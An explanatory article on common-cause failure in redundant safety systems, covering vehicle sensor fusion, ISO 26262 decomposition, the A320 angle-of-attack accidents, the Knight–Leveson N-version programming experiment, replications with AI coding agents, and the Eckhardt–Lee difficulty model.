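# Common-cause failure across diverse sensors and independently trained perception networks

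## What independent failure means for a car with several sensors

An automated vehicle has several sensors, usually cameras, lidar and radar, and neural networks that turn their signals into a list of nearby objects. Carmakers fit more than one sensor partly because each measures something different and partly for safety, since the lidar may detect a pedestrian that the camera misses. According to a common safety argument, if each of two systems misses one pedestrian in 10,000, both will miss the same pedestrian only once in 100 million.

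Multiplying two systems' failure probabilities gives the probability that both fail only if the failures are independent. Fog, a fault in a shared power supply or the same gap in both sets of training data can make both fail at the same time. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and it can make the true probability hundreds of times higher than the product.

### Sensors, channels and demands

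A camera's lens focuses light onto an image sensor, and a processor turns the readings into a picture. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) rates cameras as the richest of the three sensors for identifying objects. Distance is harder to determine because software has to estimate it from geometry. Glare, bad weather and sudden changes in light also degrade the picture.

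Lidar emits laser light and measures distance from the time the light takes to return, or from a shift in its frequency. This produces an accurate three-dimensional cloud of points. Fog and rain scatter the beam, and absorbent surfaces reflect little of it.

Radar does the same with radio waves a few millimetres long, and it measures speed and direction as well as distance. Darkness hardly affects it, and weather affects it less than it affects the other two sensors. Its weakness is that waves bouncing off several surfaces can make it detect an object where there is none.

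A **channel** is one complete path from sensor to output that is meant to detect a hazard on its own, such as a camera plus the network that interprets its images. A **demand** is one occasion on which a channel must produce the right output, such as when a pedestrian is ahead of the car. A channel can fail either by not reporting a real object (a **miss**) or by reporting an object that is not there (a **ghost**).

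A demand has to be defined carefully. Berk, Kroll and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors*, start from single measurement cycles, which last a twentieth of a second in their worked example. They point out that errors in successive cycles are correlated, because a rain gust or a poorly reflecting object stays in view for seconds. Twenty frames of the same pedestrian are therefore far from twenty independent trials. An error in a single cycle also usually does little harm, since driver-assistance systems react only to information that persists over several cycles. Counting each pedestrian as one demand avoids much of this trouble.

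Two sensor channels are redundant only if each can detect the hazard alone, and complementary if each supplies part of the answer, as when a camera classifies an object and a radar locates it. Berk and colleagues rightly exclude the complementary arrangement from their calculation. If the car needs both parts, losing either one is enough to cause a failure, so the probability of failure is not the product of the two channels' failure probabilities.

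The point at which the car combines its data also matters. In late fusion, each sensor has its own network that produces a list of objects, and a last step compares or merges the lists. In other cars, one network takes in the raw data from all the sensors and produces a single list. Many designs fall between these two. A car with a single network has only one channel, even if it has a camera, a lidar and a radar. It can still benefit from the extra sensors, because the network may find in the lidar data what the camera image lacks. But there is no second output to reveal the network's own mistakes, so the car's failure probability can't be calculated by multiplying the failure probabilities of two channels.

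### Independence and how to measure its absence

When two channels, A and B, face the same demands, their failures are **independent** if a failure of A does not change the probability that B fails. The probability that both fail is then the product of their separate failure probabilities.

Three quantities describe how far a real pair of channels, A and B, departs from independence. The **conditional failure probability** is the probability that B fails on a demand where A has failed. The **dependence ratio** is the observed rate of joint failure divided by the rate that independence predicts, so it equals 1 for independent channels. The **failure correlation**, written ρ, is the Pearson correlation between the two channels' records, with failures recorded as 1 and successes as 0. It is 0 under independence and 1 if the channels always fail together.

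For two channels with the same failure probability p, the definition of the correlation reduces to

ρ = (P(both fail) − p²) / (p − p²)

and solving for the joint probability gives

P(both fail) = p² + ρp(1 − p).

The first term is the probability that both channels fail if they are independent, and the second is the amount that dependence adds. Dividing the sum by p gives the probability that one channel fails given that the other has, p + ρ(1 − p). This exceeds ρ by p(1 − ρ), which is never more than p. For rare failures, the correlation and the conditional failure probability are therefore nearly the same number, as Berk and colleagues also note. A correlation of 0.01, for example, means that when one channel has missed the pedestrian, the other will miss the same pedestrian about one time in a hundred. The difference matters if ρ is as small as p, since at ρ = 0 the conditional probability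 is p, not zero.

With p at one failure in 10,000 demands, the formula gives these values:

| Failure correlation ρ | Both channels fail about once in | Conditional failure probability | Dependence ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 million demands | 0.01% | 1 |
| 0.001 | 9 million | 0.11% | 11 |
| 0.01 | 1 million | 1.01% | 101 |
| 0.1 | 100,000 | 10% | about 1,000 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 100% | 10,000 |

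A correlation of 0.01 between the channels' failures, which would be negligible in most of statistics, makes joint failure a hundred times more likely than it would be if the failures were independent. The independent term, p², is so small that almost any dependence term exceeds it. At ρ = 0.01, p² accounts for only one joint failure in every hundred. Making both channels ten times less likely to fail would not restore the independence argument, because p² would fall a hundredfold but the joint failure rate, at the same correlation, would fall only about tenfold.

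The simple interpretation of ρ holds for channels that are equally reliable. Suppose channel A fails once in 10,000 demands and channel B once in 100. Even if B fails every time A does, the correlation between their failures is only about 0.1, because most of B's failures happen without A. For unequal channels, it is safer to quote the conditional failure probability and state which channel's failure it is conditional on.

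**Conditional independence** means that the product rule holds within each circumstance, such as fog or clear air, but not necessarily over all driving. Suppose one demand in 100 occurs in fog, and each channel misses one object in 200 in fog and one in 20,000 otherwise. Each channel then misses about one in 10,000 overall, as before. If the channels are independent within each condition, joint misses in fog alone occur at a rate of 0.01 × (1/200)², or one in four million demands. That is about 25 times the rate given by multiplying the two overall miss rates. The channels do not affect each other, but a miss by the camera raises the probability that the car is in fog from 1% to about 50%, and fog also makes the lidar more likely to miss.

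Berk and colleagues calculate a single sensor's overall error rate by weighting its rates in sun, rain, snow and cloud by how often each condition occurs. This is correct for one sensor, but squaring that average to get the joint rate for two sensors is a mistake, because joint failures are concentrated in bad weather, a pattern that is not visible in the average.

### What the voting rule changes

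How much a given correlation costs depends on the rule that turns several outputs into one action.

| Rule | The car overlooks a real object if | The car reacts to a ghost if |
|---|---|---|
| Act if either of two channels reports an object | both miss it | either reports one |
| Act only if both of two channels agree | either misses it | both report the same one |
| Act if two of three channels agree | at least two miss it | at least two report the same one |

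The multiplied figure of one in 100 million applies only to misses, and only under the rule in the top row, where the car brakes if either channel detects an obstacle. That rule also makes the car brake more often for ghosts, which are obstacles that aren't there. If each channel produces a ghost on one occasion in 10,000, the car brakes unnecessarily on nearly two in 10,000, and braking hard on a motorway for no reason is itself a hazard. Requiring both channels to agree makes unnecessary braking rarer but misses more common.

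Whether dependence between failures shortens a system's life varies with how many working components the system needs. Julitz, Tordeux and colleagues (2024), in *Reliability of Redundant M-Out-Of-N Architectures With Dependent Components*, simulated the lifetimes of three-component systems and varied how strongly the components' failures depended on each other. Dependence shortened the life of systems that need only one working component. It lengthened the life of systems that need all three, because failures that coincide stop such a system once instead of three times. For systems that need two of three, the result was mixed and varied with the statistic used. When all three components could fail from one cause, the median lifetime did not change, but the most likely lifetime fell.

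Majority voting is the usual compromise between misses and false detections, and it relies on independent failures as heavily as the either-channel rule does. If three independent channels each miss one object in 10,000, a majority vote will miss about three in 100 million. With a correlation of 0.01 between the misses of each pair of channels, the vote will miss between about one and three in a million, depending on how often all three channels fail together.

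Berk and colleagues analyzed a stricter case in which three identical sensors each make one safety-relevant error in ten million hours and the system takes a majority vote. If the errors were independent, the system would err 4.2 × 10⁻¹⁹ times per hour, a rate with no physical meaning. A correlation of 0.00001 multiplies that rate by about seven million. They consider the majority vote a conservative stand-in for modern fusion software, which would probably do better. Even if it does, the system would remain sensitive to correlation, because the error rate under independence is a product of very small probabilities.

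### Two wrong sensors against one right one

A majority vote has a further weakness that the either-channel rule lacks. It can throw away a correct answer.

On 27 November 2008 an Airbus A320 crashed into the sea near Perpignan in southern France during a flight to check its systems at the end of a lease. All seven people on board died, according to *Information Sheet I* from the BEA, the French air accident investigation bureau. The aircraft had three angle-of-attack sensors, vanes that turn with the airflow to measure the angle at which air meets the aircraft. If the angle is too steep, the wing stalls, and the flight-control computers are supposed to intervene before that happens.

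Albright's case study of the accident reproduces the findings of the bureau's final report. Three days before the flight, workers had rinsed dust off the fuselage without covering the sensors, and water got into sensors 1 and 2. The water froze at cruising altitude. Within about two minutes both vanes had stuck at normal values for cruising flight, 4.2 and 3.8 degrees, and the crew received no warning.

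The German investigation bureau, BFU (2015), described the computers' selection rule in an interim report on a later incident with an A321, an aircraft of the same family. The computers compare each sensor's value with the mean of all three and reject any sensor whose value differs too much from it. If sensors 1 and 2 pass this check, the computers use only those two. Near Perpignan, the two frozen sensors agreed with each other, so the computers used their values and excluded the one sensor that still worked.

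The crew then deliberately slowed the aircraft at low altitude to see the stall protection activate, but it never did. Sensor 3 did trigger a stall warning, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's summary of the final report. The captain responded, but the crew lost control and the aircraft hit the water about a minute later. Besides the sensors, the French investigators faulted the improvised test, which the crew began at about 4,000 feet, although the manufacturer's manual placed it at about 14,000.

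Perpignan was a miss, and the A321 incident near Pamplona in November 2014 was a ghost. Sensors 1 and 2 again froze at nearly the same angle, this time during the climb. The maximum angle the computers permit decreases as the aircraft flies faster, so the frozen reading eventually exceeded the limit, and the computers pushed the nose down in response to a stall that was not happening. The aircraft descended at up to 4,000 feet per minute before the crew stopped the descent. About a minute after the episode began, the computers rejected sensor 3, the only one with a correct reading. The crew landed safely.

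A third sensor helps a majority vote only if wrong sensors tend to disagree with one another. Twice, ice held two vanes in the same position, so the wrong sensors agreed. EASA (2012), the European aviation regulator, also recorded a case in which all the angle-of-attack sensors on an Airbus A330 jammed during one climb. As part of the remedy, a rule published by the US Department of Transportation requires upgraded computers for the A320 family that better detect blocked sensors, including several blocked at once. The A321's three sensors shared a part number, whereas a car's camera, lidar and radar work on different physical principles. These cases therefore show how a vote fails, but not how often diverse sensors would fail together.

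### Integrity decomposition

ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of vehicle electronics, makes formal use of the same reasoning. It grades safety requirements by Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A, the least strict, to D, the strictest. A higher grade requires more rigorous design, analysis and testing. Where no special safety requirement applies, ordinary quality management (QM) is enough.

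Integrity decomposition lets a developer split one strict requirement into weaker ones. *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) explains that the parts must be redundant, so that each achieves the safety goal by itself, and must be assigned to sufficiently independent elements. According to product documentation from the software maker No Magic, the valid splits of a grade D requirement are B plus B, C plus A, and D plus QM. Engineers write the first split as B(D) + B(D), with the original grade in brackets.

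Suppose that detecting a pedestrian in the car's path carries grade D. The developer could assign the task to a camera channel and a lidar channel and build each to grade B, which takes considerably less work. This is justified because a pedestrian comes to harm only if both channels fail on the same demand. If one cause can defeat both, the justification no longer holds, and only grade-B engineering protects against a grade-D hazard. Under the standard, parts that are not sufficiently independent each inherit the original grade, so both channels would need grade-D work.

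An ASIL is a grade of rigour, not a failure probability, so nobody multiplies B by B. But the developer still assumes that the camera and the lidar fail independently, as the p² calculation does. This assumption matters more than any single claim about either sensor, because the developer has used it to lower the demands on both.

Developers have to support a claim of independence with an analysis of dependent failures. Julitz and colleagues list the sources of dependence that the standard requires them to consider, including shared inputs, shared resources, components of identical type and insufficient immunity to the environment. But ISO states that this part of the standard does not address the nominal performance of electronic systems, meaning how well they do their job when nothing is broken. Interference from the environment counts mainly as a performance limitation, which Possenti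 and colleagues assign to a separate standard, ISO 21448. A developer can give the camera and the lidar separate power supplies, wiring and processors, and both may still miss the same pedestrian in fog with every component working.

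## The Knight–Leveson experiment on separately written programs

Two channels can fail on the same demand, even when no part has broken, because their designers made the same mistake. Researchers first measured how often this happens in software. Programs do not wear out, so their failures come from programmers' mistakes, such as a wrong formula or a forgotten case. Hardware engineers had long protected against failures by running identical computers side by side, but, as the computer scientist Algirdas Avizienis explained, copying a program also copies its faults.

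In 1977–78 Avizienis and Liming Chen proposed **N-version programming** as a remedy. Separate teams write N programs from one specification, the programs run in parallel on the same inputs, and the system acts on the majority output. They conjectured that separate teams would rarely introduce identical faults.

If the conjecture held, each program could be less reliable than a program running alone would have to be. Some advocates expected to save on testing, and one suggestion was to buy the programs by mail order from hobbyists. Integrity decomposition similarly replaces one strict requirement with two weaker ones. By the mid-1980s the Airbus A310 already had two different programs controlling its slats and flaps, and the Swedish railways ran two programs for signalling around Gothenburg. Both systems switched to a safe state if their programs disagreed, so the danger was that both programs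 would make the same error at once.

Nobody could test the conjecture as it stood because "rarely" had no numerical definition. But some engineers were assuming statistical independence in their reliability calculations, and that assumption could be tested.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million inputs

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Earlier experiments could not settle the question. In two of them, the researchers accepted an output as correct whenever both programs agreed, which hides any error the programs share.

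Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine programs and students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote 18, all in Pascal. The task, which came from an aerospace company, was a simplified missile-defence decision. Each program receives a set of parameters and up to 100 points in a plane, which represent radar echoes. It checks fifteen geometric conditions, such as whether some of the points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and combines the answers to decide whether to launch an interceptor.

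The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. They sent questions by e-mail, and if a question exposed a general flaw in the specification, everyone received the answer. They could consult textbooks, as programmers at two separate companies could.

Each program then had to pass 200 randomly generated acceptance tests. Every program got a different set, because a common set would have removed the same faults from all of them. A program that fails on one input in a thousand has an 82% chance of passing 200 such tests, so the tests could reject programs that failed often but would usually miss rare faults.

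Between May and September 1984, fifteen computers ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs. Each program had to produce 241 yes-or-no values per input, most of them intermediate results. Knight and Leveson recorded a failure if the program crashed or if any value differed from that of a reference program, which had already run on several million test cases in an earlier experiment. They estimated that the million inputs corresponded to about twenty years of operation, assuming that radar picks up something unusual every ten minutes.

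The programs were reliable, and most were more reliable than their programmers had guessed. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. The worst failed 9,656 times, just under 1% of inputs. Yet on 1,255 inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input.

| Programs failing on the same input | Number of inputs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
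| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

On more than half of these inputs, at least three programs failed.

### The number that independence predicts

Even independent programs sometimes fail on the same input by chance. If two programs fail independently, one on fᵢ of a million inputs and the other on fⱼ, they should both fail on about fᵢfⱼ/1,000,000 inputs. For example, program 3 failed 2,297 times and program 20 failed 936 times, so chance would produce about two joint failures, but they failed together on 325 inputs.

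Adding up this prediction over all 351 pairs gives the expected total. The sum of all the pair products equals half the difference between the square of the total number of failures and the sum of the squares of the individual counts. The published failure counts add up to 18,962, and their squares add up to 104,214,398, so

(18,962² − 104,214,398) / (2 × 1,000,000) ≈ 127.7.

This slightly overcounts, because an input on which three programs fail counts as three pairs. Correcting for this removes about one input, leaving 127 expected against 1,255 observed. The Shape of Code blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) gives the same figure. The dependence ratio is therefore about 10.

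Knight and Leveson calculated the probability of a joint failure directly from the programs' individual failure probabilities p₁ to p₂₇:

P(no failure) = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇)

P(two or more fail) = 1 − P(no failure) − P(exactly one fails).

They then asked how far the observed count lay from the prediction, measured in standard deviations. With n inputs, K observed joint failures and P the probability that two or more programs fail, the statistic is

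z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1 − P)).

If the programs failed independently, the count would have a mean of about 127 and a standard deviation of about 11. The observed count is about 1,128 higher, or about 100 standard deviations (Knight and Leveson reported z = 100.51). A z above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99% confidence.

The overall ratio of 10 understates how closely some programs failed together. About 90 of the 127 expected joint failures come from pairs that include the worst program, which failed so often that it would have coincided with others by chance. Program 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and program 20, from Irvine, failed on all of them. That pair would be expected to have 0.3 joint failures by chance. Their failure correlation is about 0.59, although they were written on opposite sides of the country.

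### Two shared mistakes

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs. By their preliminary count, about half involved two or more programs.

Several conditions require comparing two angles, and four programmers compared the cosines instead. This is equivalent in exact arithmetic, because between 0 and 180 degrees a larger angle always has a smaller cosine. But the cosine hardly changes near either end of that range. For example, the cosines of 0.1 and 0.2 degrees differ by less than five millionths. The programmers had to make all such comparisons with a supplied function of limited precision, which could treat the cosines of two different angles as equal.

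Another mistake was in testing whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can do this by taking one point as the vertex and measuring the angle between the directions to the other two. The angle is 0 degrees if the vertex is at one end and 180 degrees if it is between the other two. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. This mistake made one program fail on 231 inputs and another on 37, all of which were among the 231.

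The number of identical faults in a set of programs is a poor guide to how often they fail together. The cosine mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of the four programs, but it made more than one of them fail on the same input only eight times. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) also found that apparently different errors could cause correlated failures, because some inputs were difficult for several parts of the solution.

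Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which they had rewritten to remove the ambiguities found when researchers used an earlier version in another experiment. Neither mistake came from misreading the requirements, so clearer wording would not obviously have prevented either one. The programmers who compared cosines misunderstood limited-precision arithmetic, and those who forgot the 180-degree case overlooked a possibility in the geometry.

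The programs in the 1986 Knight–Leveson experiment were unusual because they failed together without an ambiguous specification. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) found that specifications were the main source of common faults in most early experiments. In one experiment, on reactor protection, 10 of the 18 faults left after acceptance testing came from the specification. Removing ambiguity is therefore worthwhile, but it does not prevent every common failure.

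### The critics and the reply

Avizienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, argued that the experiment had not tested N-version programming properly. Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990).

Critics objected to the use of "classroom programmers". Knight and Leveson replied that all the university experiments had used students, including those of their critics. One Irvine participant had more than ten years of professional experience, yet that person's program failed on some of the same inputs as the program of a Virginia student with no such experience. Knight and Leveson also doubted that professionals would share fewer errors, since students might make more random ones. No experiment had compared the two groups, so the question stayed open.

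The critics also said the problem was too small to leave room for diversity. The 1986 programs ran from 327 to 1,004 lines, and the Pascal program in a later UCLA experiment had 1,288, all tiny by industrial standards. The UCLA specification was 64 pages long, compared with six for the 1986 experiment, but Knight and Leveson thought it left programmers less freedom to differ because it prescribed algorithms and data structures. They had conceded in 1986 that their result applied only to duplicating small pieces of a large system.

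Joseph considered 200 acceptance tests unacceptable for life-critical software. Knight and Leveson agreed that their procedures would not be enough for such software, and said the acceptance test served to exclude unsuitable programs from the experiment. In 1986 they had made the stronger claim that it was equivalent to a very elaborate industrial test. Their better argument was that the average program failed on 0.07% of inputs, a lower rate than in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. They also cited work by Shimeall and Leveson in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused correlated failures. Test designers may overlook the same cases as programmers.

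Finally, the critics cited the UCLA experiment, which had found very few identical faults. But the UCLA researchers had not published failure rates or tested for independence. A NASA-led group that included Kelly, one of the critics, tested programs developed by a method close to UCLA's and also rejected independence. The group's study, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, covered twenty programs written by sixty programmers at four universities.

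Bishop raised a more technical doubt, that the structure of the missile problem may have made joint failures more frequent. Many of its conditions are met if any one group of points satisfies them, so a program's error on one group is masked whenever another group satisfies the condition. Even unrelated errors in two programs can then surface on the same inputs, where nothing masks them. Bishop calculated that this could raise the rate of joint failure ten- to a hundredfold, and thought the problem might be close to a worst case. The size of the 1986 effect may therefore not carry over to other tasks, but the dependence does, since the NASA programs offered little scope for such masking and still failed together.

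The critics were right that the development process matters. Bishop reports that a later flight-control experiment used stricter procedures and much more acceptance testing, and its programs had about 0.05 faults per thousand lines, compared with about three in the 1986 programs. Eleven of the twelve later programs had no known faults. A better process leaves fewer faults for programs to share, but it does not make the remaining failures independent.

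Knight and Leveson rejected independence for one problem and did not know whether the result would extend to others. They said that N-version programming may be less reliable than calculations based on independence predict, but never that it does not work. They advised against relying on such calculations in systems where failure could endanger lives. They suggested that an engineer could still reach a required reliability by using more versions and a model that allows for coincident errors, such as the one Eckhardt and Lee had published in 1985.

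### Programs written by AI

Writing several versions of a program was too expensive for most developers. AI coding agents, in which a language model writes a program, runs it and corrects it, have made extra versions cheap. It is again an open question whether such versions fail independently, since many models learned from overlapping collections of text and code.

In June 2026, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the 1986 experiment with coding agents in place of students (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). They used five agent systems (Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Gemini and OpenCode) and 23 models, and asked for each program in Pascal, Python and Rust. The specification, the 200 acceptance tests, the million inputs and the definition of failure followed the original. They checked the programs against a new reference program written in Python.

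Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the acceptance tests. Twelve of the others never produced the required program, five crashed and four gave wrong answers. Twenty-seven of the programs that passed (56%) never failed, compared with 22% in the 1986 experiment, while the worst of the 48 failed 10,469 times.

Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, where 115 would be expected if they failed independently. The z statistic was 29.2, again far beyond chance. The dependence ratio of 3.7 is lower than the 10 of 1986, but this does not mean that the agents' errors were more independent, because the worst program alone accounts for about 85 of the 115 expected joint failures. Without that program, the expected number falls to about 30, while at least 419 joint failures remain.

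Most of these failures came from one mistake in geometry. Two of the fifteen conditions ask whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, which means finding the smallest circle that encloses them. Many programs instead calculated the circumcircle, which passes through all three points. For a triangle with an angle above 90 degrees, the circumcircle is larger than necessary, because a circle with the longest side as its diameter contains the third point. A program with this fault can conclude that the points do not fit when they do.

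Changing the vendor or language did not prevent the mistake, which appeared in Pascal, Python and Rust and in the output of several agent systems. None of the admitted Codex programs failed, however. Within each language, two or more programs failed together on 419 inputs. These must be nearly the same inputs in each language, because there were only 429 such inputs in total. The 21 programs that failed at least once form 210 pairs. In 121 of those pairs, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs, which is possible only if 16 of the programs had identical failure records.

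Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. That explanation fits a smaller group of failures, in which some programs compared an angle directly and others compared a full turn minus the angle. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at limited precision, much like the cosine mistake of 1986. The explanation does not fit the circumcircle mistake well, because whether three points fit inside a circle has a definite answer and the programs got it wrong.

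The researchers also simulated majority voting for all 17,296 possible groups of three programs. The mean number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 68% of the groups never failed. They call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

The averages overstate the benefit of voting. One very bad program raised the single-program mean, and discarding it would have lowered that mean from 387 to about 173 without any voting. Voting protects well against such a program because the other two outvote it, but it did almost nothing against the shared mistake. The worst groups failed 419 times, and groups that failed at least once averaged about 416 failures. A group was therefore about as bad as a single program with the common fault if two of its members shared that fault, and almost perfect otherwise.

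One specification is a narrow basis for a conclusion about AI-written programs in general. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (July 2026) used a much broader sample of 224 programming-contest problems, twelve language models, five programming languages and three styles of prompt. They left out the largest models of the time, partly because of cost. They also removed problems that nearly all or almost none of the programs solved, so the rates describe problems of middling difficulty. They compared only programs that passed three basic tests.

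For each pair of programs, they compared the number of shared failed tests with the number expected by chance. On average, 65.9% of pairs shared significantly more failed tests than chance would produce, rising to 71.8% on edge cases such as inputs of the maximum permitted size. Their baseline treats all tests as equally hard, which they list as a limitation because a hard test that many programs fail will look like dependence. That dependence still matters for a voting system, because the vote fails on such a test whatever makes it hard.

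Voting raised average reliability only a little, from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. Nogueira and colleagues divided the gain from voting by the gain expected if the programs failed independently, and got 0.43 for three programs and 0.44 for five. When all the programs came from one model, the fraction dropped to 0.27 and 0.24. Mixing models helped considerably. Changing the programming language helped less, and changing the prompt hardly helped at all, even when the prompt asked for an unconventional solution. No combination did better than the best single model. The strongest pair of models reached 0.97, and one member of that pair reached 0.98 alone.

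The researchers also inspected about 650 faulty programs by hand. For one problem, 34 programs showed 16 different patterns of failed tests, but most came from the same error in reasoning. The programs used totals such as a grid's dimensions, rather than its layout, to judge whether its regions were connected. The contest problems had precise specifications, so ambiguity is not a good explanation for this overlap. Nogueira and colleagues nevertheless attribute the 1986 result partly to ambiguous specifications, which Knight and Leveson had denied.

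### Whether voting pays despite dependence

Even if separately written programs do not fail independently, voting among them can be worth its cost if it improves reliability more than spending the same money another way. Hatton (1997), in *N-version design versus one good version*, argued that it does. He read the evidence as showing that several diverse programs of ordinary quality, run in parallel, are significantly more reliable than one program built to the highest standard of the time. He considered them cost-effective in the long run, especially where failure is expensive.

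The 1986 data support part of this argument. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, a reply with nearly the same title, used them to calculate that a single program failed on about 700 inputs in a million on average and a majority vote of three on about 37, a 19-fold improvement. If the programs had failed independently, the published failure counts imply that the vote would have failed on about one input in a million, an improvement of more than 600-fold. An engineer who assumed independence would have underestimated the vote's failure rate by a factor of about 34, but would still have had a much better system than one average program.

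Hatton also expected the advantage of voting to grow as programs improve. Littlewood and colleagues tested this on the 1986 data by removing the worst programs one at a time. The improvement from voting fell from 19-fold to 7-fold at first, then rose to 92-fold by the time they had removed fifteen programs. This broadly fits Hatton's expectation, although the highest figures are based on very few joint failures.

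The NASA programs showed the opposite trend. The researchers had run them in six conditions, some with simulated sensor faults. In the condition where single programs were most reliable, with 38 failures per million inputs, voting reduced failures only about twofold. In a condition with 6,387 failures per million, it reduced them 64-fold. Littlewood and colleagues accepted that neither experiment had been designed to answer this question, but they rejected Hatton's general rule because the results conflicted. Their preliminary modelling showed that dependence can rise or fall as programs improve.

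Whether three ordinary programs beat one good program therefore depends on how often those particular programs fail together. Littlewood and colleagues considered this no easier to measure than the reliability of the whole system, because a highly reliable system fails so rarely that counting its failures takes a very long period of observation.

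## Why separate development does not make failures independent

The programmers in the 1986 experiment did not discuss their work with each other, yet their programs often failed on the same inputs. A year earlier, *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) had given a general reason to expect this. It showed that when some inputs are harder to get right than others, separately developed programs fail together more often than independence predicts, even if no team influences another. The same mathematics applies to a camera and a lidar, with fog or distance as the source of difficulty.

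### The difficulty function

The Eckhardt–Lee model treats both the input x and the program as random. The probability of each input reflects how people use the system. A team could write many different programs from one specification, and the model treats the one it writes as a random draw from them. Separate development means that one team's draw does not affect another's.

The **difficulty function** θ(x) is the probability that a program drawn this way fails on input x. If θ(x) = 0.3, three in ten of the programs a team might write would fail on x.

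The probability of a joint failure follows in three steps:

1. On a random input, one version fails with probability E[θ], the average of θ(x) over all inputs, weighted by how often each input occurs.
2. On one particular input x, two versions both fail with probability θ(x)², because the draws are separate.
3. On a random input, two versions both fail with probability E[θ²], the average of those squares.

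The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance, so

P(both fail) = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is the prediction under independence. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if θ(x) is the same for every input that occurs. Two versions therefore fail independently only if all inputs are equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications.

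Two coins can show correlated results even when neither influences the other. Suppose both are tossed under the same condition, which is equally likely to be one where each coin lands tails with probability 0.4 or one where each does so with probability 0.6. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, so if the tosses were independent, both would land tails 25% of the time. They actually do so 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6², or 26%, of the time, because tails on one coin is evidence of the condition that favours tails, which makes tails on the other more likely.

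The gap is small because the coins' "difficulty" varies little. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an invented example with a much larger gap, in which most inputs are easy and a few are very hard.

| Input | Share of demands | Difficulty θ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0 |
| 2 | 0.1% | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.4% | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.45% | 0.7 |
| 5 | 0.05% | 0.3 |

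A single version fails on 0.58% of demands. If failures were independent, two versions would both fail on 0.0034% of demands, but they both fail on 0.37%, about 110 times as often. When one version fails, the demand is almost certainly input 3 or 4, and the other version has a 64% chance of failing too.

More reliable programs do not necessarily fail more independently. If every input were equally likely to make a version fail, failures would be independent, whatever the probability. But a very reliable program usually never fails on nearly all inputs and has a fair chance of failing on a few.

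Eckhardt and Lee also calculated how this affects a majority vote. They assumed a population of programs that fail on about two inputs in 10,000 on average, with a difficulty of zero on 99% of inputs and at most 0.1 on the rest. A majority vote among five versions would fail about a hundred times less often than a single version, while the independence formula predicts an improvement of more than 100,000-fold. A developer would need 17 versions to bring the failure probability below one in a billion, compared with five under the independence formula.

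Majority voting makes failure more likely on an input where more than half of all possible versions fail. If θ(x) = 0.6, a single version fails 60% of the time, a majority vote of three fails 65% of the time, and a majority vote of five fails 68% of the time.

### When the development methods differ

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that every team draws from the same pool of programs. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let each version have its own development method, such as a different programming language or a different way of testing. Methods A and B then have separate difficulty functions, and

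P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B. If they tend to be easy for B, the covariance is negative and the pair fails together less often than independent versions would.

Using different methods helps on average even if the covariance is positive. The product of two numbers is never more than the average of their squares, so an A–B pair fails together no more often than the average of an A–A pair and a B–B pair. That pair may still do worse than an A–A pair if method B produces much poorer programs. Littlewood and colleagues add that majority voting has no such guarantee. In some constructed cases, three equally reliable methods give a worse vote than one method used three times.

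To make two versions fail together less often than independent versions would, a developer would have to know which demands each method handles badly and choose methods with opposite weaknesses. Littlewood and colleagues point out that developers seldom know this. At best, developers know which mistakes a method makes likely, but not how often those mistakes will cause failures in use. Requiring two programming languages or two kinds of sensor is therefore forced diversity without evidence about the covariance.

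Researchers have rarely found a negative covariance. Littlewood and Miller calculated a positive covariance for the 1986 programs and a negative one for programs from an experiment in which researchers had planted errors, a case the 2001 review calls rather contrived. The calculation used 13 programs from one method and 29 from the other, far more than any real project would write.

Bishop describes a study of reactor-protection programs in which some pairs of faults never caused a joint failure, because one fault could only produce a wrong 1 and the other only a wrong 0. Whatever the correct output was, at most one of the two programs could be wrong.

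Larger collections of programs have since let researchers estimate difficulty directly. Van der Meulen (2008), in *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity*, used more than 2.5 million programs submitted to an online programming competition. For reliable programs, a second version reduced the failure probability about a hundredfold on average. Choosing the two versions from different languages (C, C++ and Pascal) reduced it only slightly further.

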